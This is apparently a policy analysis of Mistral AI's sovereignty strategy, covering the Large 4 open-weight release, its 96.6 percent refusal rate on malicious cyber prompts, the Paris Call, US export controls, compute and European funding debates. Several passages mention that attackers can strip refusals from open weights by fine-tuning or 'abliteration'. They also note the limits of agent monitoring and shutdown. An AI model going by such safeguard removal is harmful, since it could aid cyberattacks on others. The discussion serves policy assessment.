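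He gave the deputies no test or data to support the claim and did not name the Mistral model he meant. Even if it is true, the claim could prove less than he suggested, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced it, especially if the tester knows which program or file to examine. Finding a flaw is also different from writing a working attack that uses it. A fair comparison would give both models the same unexamined software, with the same time and budget, and count the flaws each found and how many it could exploit.

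If Mensch's answer was right, anyone could download abilities that Anthropic had thought dangerous enough to restrict, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that open release is free of risk. He evidently took the abilities seriously, because he told the deputies that cybersecurity was a matter for the state and another reason for France to control the technology. He considered it unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code.

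In September 2026, Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch also called for systems to contain AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) because they can "do things that you do not expect". Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for this purpose. The monitoring is a sensible precaution for a company that wants to control its agents, but someone who wants an agent to attack a network will not install it.

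### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral handled Large 4 more cautiously than its first model. It held back the weights for about three weeks after the October 2026 preview so that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities could test the model first. The testers received a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a sensible way to look for dangers while Mistral could still change or cancel the release. But testing the model before most customers had built anything with it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only applications need attention.

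Mistral also used the delay to improve the model. Stanciuc reports that three more weeks of training raised its score on a test of coding agents from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who tested only the early October version therefore tested a weaker model than the one Mistral later published. Stanciuc adds that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough they were.

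When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it also reported that the model refused an average of 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests across three public sets of test prompts. That was the highest rate among the open models the company measured, whereas in 2023 Mistral had released a model with no moderation. About one request in 30 still got through. More importantly, the figure applies only to the model as released. Wallace and colleagues criticised developers of open models for relying on this kind of test, because a determined attacker will alter the model first, and their own experiment reduced refusals to almost zero. The refusal rate is useful to a company that runs Large 4 unmodified and worries about its own users, but it is little help in judging what a skilled criminal could do with the weights.

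The independent results that Mistral cites mostly measure ability. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored Large 4 at 51 percent for finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws. The consultancy Booz Allen said the model matched other leading models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. Both results matter for safety because attackers also need to find flaws, but neither measures how well the safeguards work.

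Large 4 probably counts as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act, though this is an estimate. It uses roughly 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25

The hardware gives another way to check. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum in a common number format, the cluster would reach the threshold in 30 days. At half that speed it would take two months, and training a flagship model can easily take that long. Only Mistral's training records or a decision by the Commission could establish whether Large 4 exceeded the threshold. If it did, the stricter duties apply despite its open weights.

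### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, eleven days after the release, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including France and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, but also includes France and Mistral.

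The signatories accepted several ideas that Mensch and the French government had resisted in 2023. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities. Developers, including Mistral, also acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, including by "abliteration", a technique that suppresses the internal signals behind a model's refusals. They said it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

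France has moved less on enforcement. In 2023 it wanted codes of conduct without immediate penalties. The Paris Call has no penalties either, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes any copy of Large 4 that someone else has downloaded. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

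## Open models as a counter to US dominance and a route to sovereignty

Mensch's strategy is to displace established players by giving models away, because a company cannot charge much for a closed model if people can download a similar one for free. In his May 2026 testimony, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, he also asked the deputies to think of sovereignty as leverage, as businesspeople do, rather than as isolation. He argued that Europe has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services from the United States, but gains leverage by making some of them and exporting a few. He accepted that Europe could not compete without foreign suppliers.

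In July, Mistral's CEO made the argument to companies in a LinkedIn post. He warned that providers of closed models were forcing customers to let them retain data and gaining "immense leverage" over customers' businesses, according to Stan's *Mistral CEO* (2026). He also accused some AI labs of using what they learn to target their most successful customers. Stan notes that the CEO gave no evidence for this accusation and that his advice leads companies to Mistral's own products.

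The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* describes an experiment that partly supports the advice. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an open model on investors' own evaluations. The tuned model reached 84.7 percent accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2 percent for the best frontier model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The two firms ran the test themselves, and both have products to sell. The open model was Qwen, from China, so the result supports having the weights but is little evidence of who should make them.

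In his essay "Build or surrender", published on 15 October, Mensch called leaving frontier models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake", according to Constantin (2026) in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. He wrote that Europe had done the same with the internet and now pays American cloud and software providers more than 260 billion euros a year. He thought AI would be worse, because the internet runs on protocols that nobody owns, while the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available.

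He then conceded that open models solve only part of the problem, because those who do not help build them have no say in what comes next, when, or under which licence. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, agrees and applies the point to Mistral, whose customers had to wait to learn Large 4's licence. Cornelißen argues that a model from Paris is as foreign to a company in Cologne as one from San Francisco, though the legal framework is a real advantage.

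Some evidence suggests that open models put pressure on the incumbents. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they limit what closed labs can charge even without winning much of the market. But Mensch told the deputies that American companies' share of cloud and AI was still growing, although Mistral's own sales suggested that this might be starting to change in AI. Open models can also displace Mistral. *造，还是投降？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that one Mistral customer halved its costs by switching to the Chinese open models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers. A single case in a commentary is weak evidence, though the effect is unsurprising.

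Macron has not always based his case on openness. His praise for Mistral in Toulouse in 2023 would have applied equally to a company with only closed models. The Paris Call, by contrast, refers to the benefits of open-weight development.

### Three goals

In his testimony, Mensch uses "sovereignty" to cover three goals: a supply of AI that no foreign power can cut off, profits and research that stay in Europe, and a European say over the content and language of models.

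A secure supply depends mainly on having the weights. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and needs the developer again only for a newer version. Mistral seems to accept this. In August 2026 it began hosting the Chinese model GLM-5.2 under the same regional controls as its own models, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. A closed French model would offer some protection against Washington, but its users would still depend on Mistral to keep it running.

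For Europe to keep the profits from AI, the model's maker must be European, but the model can be closed. Mensch estimated that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs 50 billion dollars over five years, or 10 billion a year, and brings in about 20 billion a year. Electricity is about 10 percent of the cost. If Europe supplied only the power, he argued, 90 percent of the value would go elsewhere and fund someone else's research. A closed model might earn its maker more than an open one, because rivals couldn't host it. Mistral restricts the hosting of Large 4 for much the same reason.

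His larger figures are less reliable. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10 percent of its payroll on AI, and he expected all of Europe to spend at that rate within three or four years, or about 1 trillion euros a year. If Europe imported that AI, its trade deficit would grow by the same amount. Later in the hearing he put the total at 8 trillion, based on 10,000 euros a year for each of 400 million people, but those figures give 4 trillion. Eight trillion would be more than 40 percent of the EU's annual economic output. His point about the trade balance does not depend on numbers this large, since Europe already pays heavily for American software.

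Europeans need both open weights and a European developer to have a say over a model's content and language. Mensch said that models shape culture, language and ethics, so a country that imports them also imports choices made in the United States or China. Users with the weights can fine-tune a model to write better Slovenian or to answer questions that its developer wanted it to avoid. But fine-tuning is a poor substitute for including years of Slovenian text in the original training, which a European developer has more reason to do. According to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a group of European companies led by Italy's Domyn is training a frontier model that will support every official EU language. Mensch said this goal did not directly concern Mistral, which has no significant consumer business.

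Mistral's requests to governments mostly serve the second goal. At the hearing, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its public affairs director, supported a preference for European suppliers in public procurement, and Mistral calls for more demand for "homegrown AI" in a policy paper. A closed European model would qualify under either proposal. Mensch estimated that public contracts already bring in about 20 percent of the company's software revenue.

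### The withdrawal of June 2026

Mensch also told the deputies that losing access to AI was not a theoretical risk. A month later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Americans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model along with Europeans, although Caudron writes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Washington cut off European access. According to VUB, a university in Brussels, the US government had decided that only American citizens could use the model, and Anthropic responded by taking it offline for all customers. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check who was a citizen.

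Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days after Anthropic put it on general sale on 9 June, and any that had could go back to what they used the week before. 虎嗅网 therefore overstates the harm when it describes European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly losing their best tools. The precedent is more worrying than the outage, because the US government could issue the same order for a model that hospitals had used for two years, and European governments would have no vote on it.

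If a ministry uses a closed American language model to sort and answer letters from the public, an order like the one in June would stop the work at once. The ministry could take its instructions and test cases to another provider, but that provider may be subject to the same government.

If the ministry runs an open model on an American cloud, an order against the model's developer does not remove the ministry's copy, but an order against the cloud company would still cut it off from the machines. The ministry might recover in days if it had stored the weights and its data elsewhere and reserved other machines, but it could need months if it had to buy them. Confidentiality is also at risk, because the US Cloud Act allows American authorities to demand data from American companies even when the data are in Europe. Herblin-Stoop told the deputies that a local subsidiary was therefore not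 enough to make a cloud sovereign. Mistral's own cloud lets customers keep processing in Europe, though limited transfers may go to subcontractors outside Europe.

If the ministry had run an open model on its own machines, the June order would not have affected it. The United States could stop selling the ministry replacement chips, but the chips it already had would keep working, giving it years to find an alternative. The ministry would have to pay for the hardware and for staff to run it, and would probably have to accept a weaker model than Fable 5. Control of the machines matters more for keeping a service running than the nationality of the company that trained the model.

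### Chips, capital and computing power

Mistral depends on American chips as much as the ministry does. It trains its models on hardware from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that Mistral borrowed 722 million euros for data centres with Nvidia chips. If Washington blocked new sales to Europe, Mistral could keep serving its existing models for years but would struggle to train competitive new ones.

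Mensch's idea of leverage offers a partial answer. Chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce Nvidia's best chips, so a US embargo would invite retaliation. ASML is also a large shareholder in Mistral. Its machines are probably Europe's best source of leverage in AI, but that leverage doesn't depend on open models or on Mistral.

Mistral's capital is also partly American. Mensch told the deputies that venture capital firms owned less than 30 percent of the company, and that he would gladly have taken European ones but there were none. In July, The Decoder put the share held by US investors at about 30 percent. In September Mistral raised another 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, so the new shares made up about a seventh of the company. South Korea's Samsung led the round,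 with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads. Luxembourg, BlackRock's funds and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed also invested. Without the size of each stake, it is impossible to say whether the American share rose or fell.

American shareholders cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so they pose little threat to supply. They take some of the profits abroad, as Mensch admitted, although European investors in the American funds receive part of that money. The greater danger would be a sale of the whole company. Mensch said Mistral turns down offers and intends to stay independent and eventually list on the stock market.

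Computing power is a more serious limitation. In May, Mensch described clusters of 25 and 40 megawatts and an 80-megawatt site planned in France for 2027. He hoped to reach 1 gigawatt by 2028 or 2029 and said even that would not be enough. By August, Mistral was promising "up to" 1 gigawatt by 2030. Constantin reports that Mistral plans to increase its capacity sixfold within a year and raise more capital.

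At Mensch's price of 50 billion dollars per gigawatt, the September round would pay for about 60 megawatts. He said that Americans were spending 1 trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, which would pay for 20 gigawatts at the same price. These figures are rough, and Mistral is also trying to borrow against long contracts with customers. But it seems unlikely to match the leading American labs in computing power this decade.

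Mistral also has to compete with American companies for electricity in France. Mensch said France had almost 9 gigawatts of surplus power on average, and feared that richer American companies would take most of it within two years. Campus IA, one of the largest French projects, south-east of Paris, will use 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. An Abu Dhabi fund is investing 35 billion euros in it, according to a deputy at the hearing, and part of the site will serve the big cloud companies. Mistral has a very small stake. Mensch defended foreign money, saying that nobody in Europe could invest on this scale and that sovereignty takes time.

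### How far behind is Large 4?

When Mistral presented Large 4 in October, it said the model would be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty* (2026). That claim still leaves China in the lead. About nine days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open model, so Mistral's claim may no longer hold.

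The Decoder wrote in July that Mistral could not really compete with the best closed models, such as Fable 5, on raw performance. Large 4 has since narrowed the gap, but the security results Mistral cites cover too little to show that it has caught up overall. A somewhat weaker model is still good enough to answer letters or summarise contracts. The gap matters more for defence and cybersecurity, where an opponent may have the better model.

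Meta's release also shows how openness can strengthen large companies. Meta sells one frontier model and can afford to make nothing on another that it gives away, which Mistral cannot do for long. Free models also need chips and hosting, so Nvidia and the large cloud companies earn money whichever model a customer downloads. Open release weakens the companies that sell access to closed models, but some of the gains go to other large American companies.

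### The dispute over building frontier AI

In her September 2026 State of the Union address, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen played down the need for European frontier models, saying Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, call this a major shift from 2025, when her address described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives for industrial AI in fields such as health, transport and manufacturing.

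Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, took the same side. According to 观察者网's retelling of a Politico report, he thought it very unrealistic to start a competitive European frontier lab now and wanted Europe to spend its resources on getting value from the technology.

Others reach this conclusion from opposite premises. Bruegel, the Brussels think tank, argues that developers copy one another so quickly that nobody can stay ahead for long, so Europe should concentrate on applications. VUB argues that the best models help to improve themselves, so others cannot catch the leaders. If Bruegel is right, Europe will be able to download a good substitute for almost any model it loses. If VUB is right, those substitutes will fall further behind, and a cut-off like the one in June will do more harm each year. VUB's premise therefore makes relying on American models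 more dangerous, even if it also makes the alternative unrealistic.

Mensch replied on 20 October that a Europe building only on foreign models would get "leftovers" and a "big trade balance problem". Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needed its own models and the whole value chain. He said companies now spend part of their software budgets on AI instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States. Cornelißen notes that both camps have a commercial interest, since Mistral is raising money to build models and companies on the other side rely on buying them.

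The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects a version of the first position in which Europe bets its industry on integration with American labs. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) says this would deepen Europe's dependence, but she also mocks the idea that all value comes from frontier models. Her view leaves room for companies to build on open models even if no European lab is at the frontier. Open models would give these companies a secure supply for now, but they would still rely on Meta or Chinese developers to keep publishing new ones.

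The Commission still has some ambitions at the frontier. In July it launched a 30-billion-euro plan for seven AI computing centres, according to 观察者网. On the day Mensch published his essay, a group of European founders and scientists called for more in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They warned that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget, now under negotiation, would not exist before 2035.

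Whether the money would be well spent depends partly on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios, based on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. If they become cheap and interchangeable, Europe can download what it needs and a national champion matters less. If each generation costs more and the best models stay distinctive, Europe has the most reason to want its own developer, but Mistral is also least likely to keep up.
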